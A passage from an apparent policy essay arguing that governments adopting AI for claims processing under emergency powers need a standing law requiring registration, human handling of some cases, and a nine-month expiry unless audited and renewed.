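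These precautions reduce the savings that make AI attractive. Employing 500 claims officers at £40,000 each costs £20 million a year. A finance minister will see that cost in every budget, while the benefit appears only if the system fails or the public rejects it. Spare officers are likely to be among the first cuts once the emergency ends and borrowing has to come down.

Governments are also least likely to insist on safeguards during a crisis, when they most need them, because a frightened public wants quick action and officials are short of time. Legislators could deal with this by passing a general law in normal times. An agency that adopts an AI system under emergency powers would have to add it to the register within a month and leave a set share of cases to people. Permission to use the system would expire after nine months unless the legislature had seen an independent audit and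 voted to renew it. Nine months of use and six months of unwinding would take 15 months, just within the 16-month limit for the agency that was losing its staff fastest.
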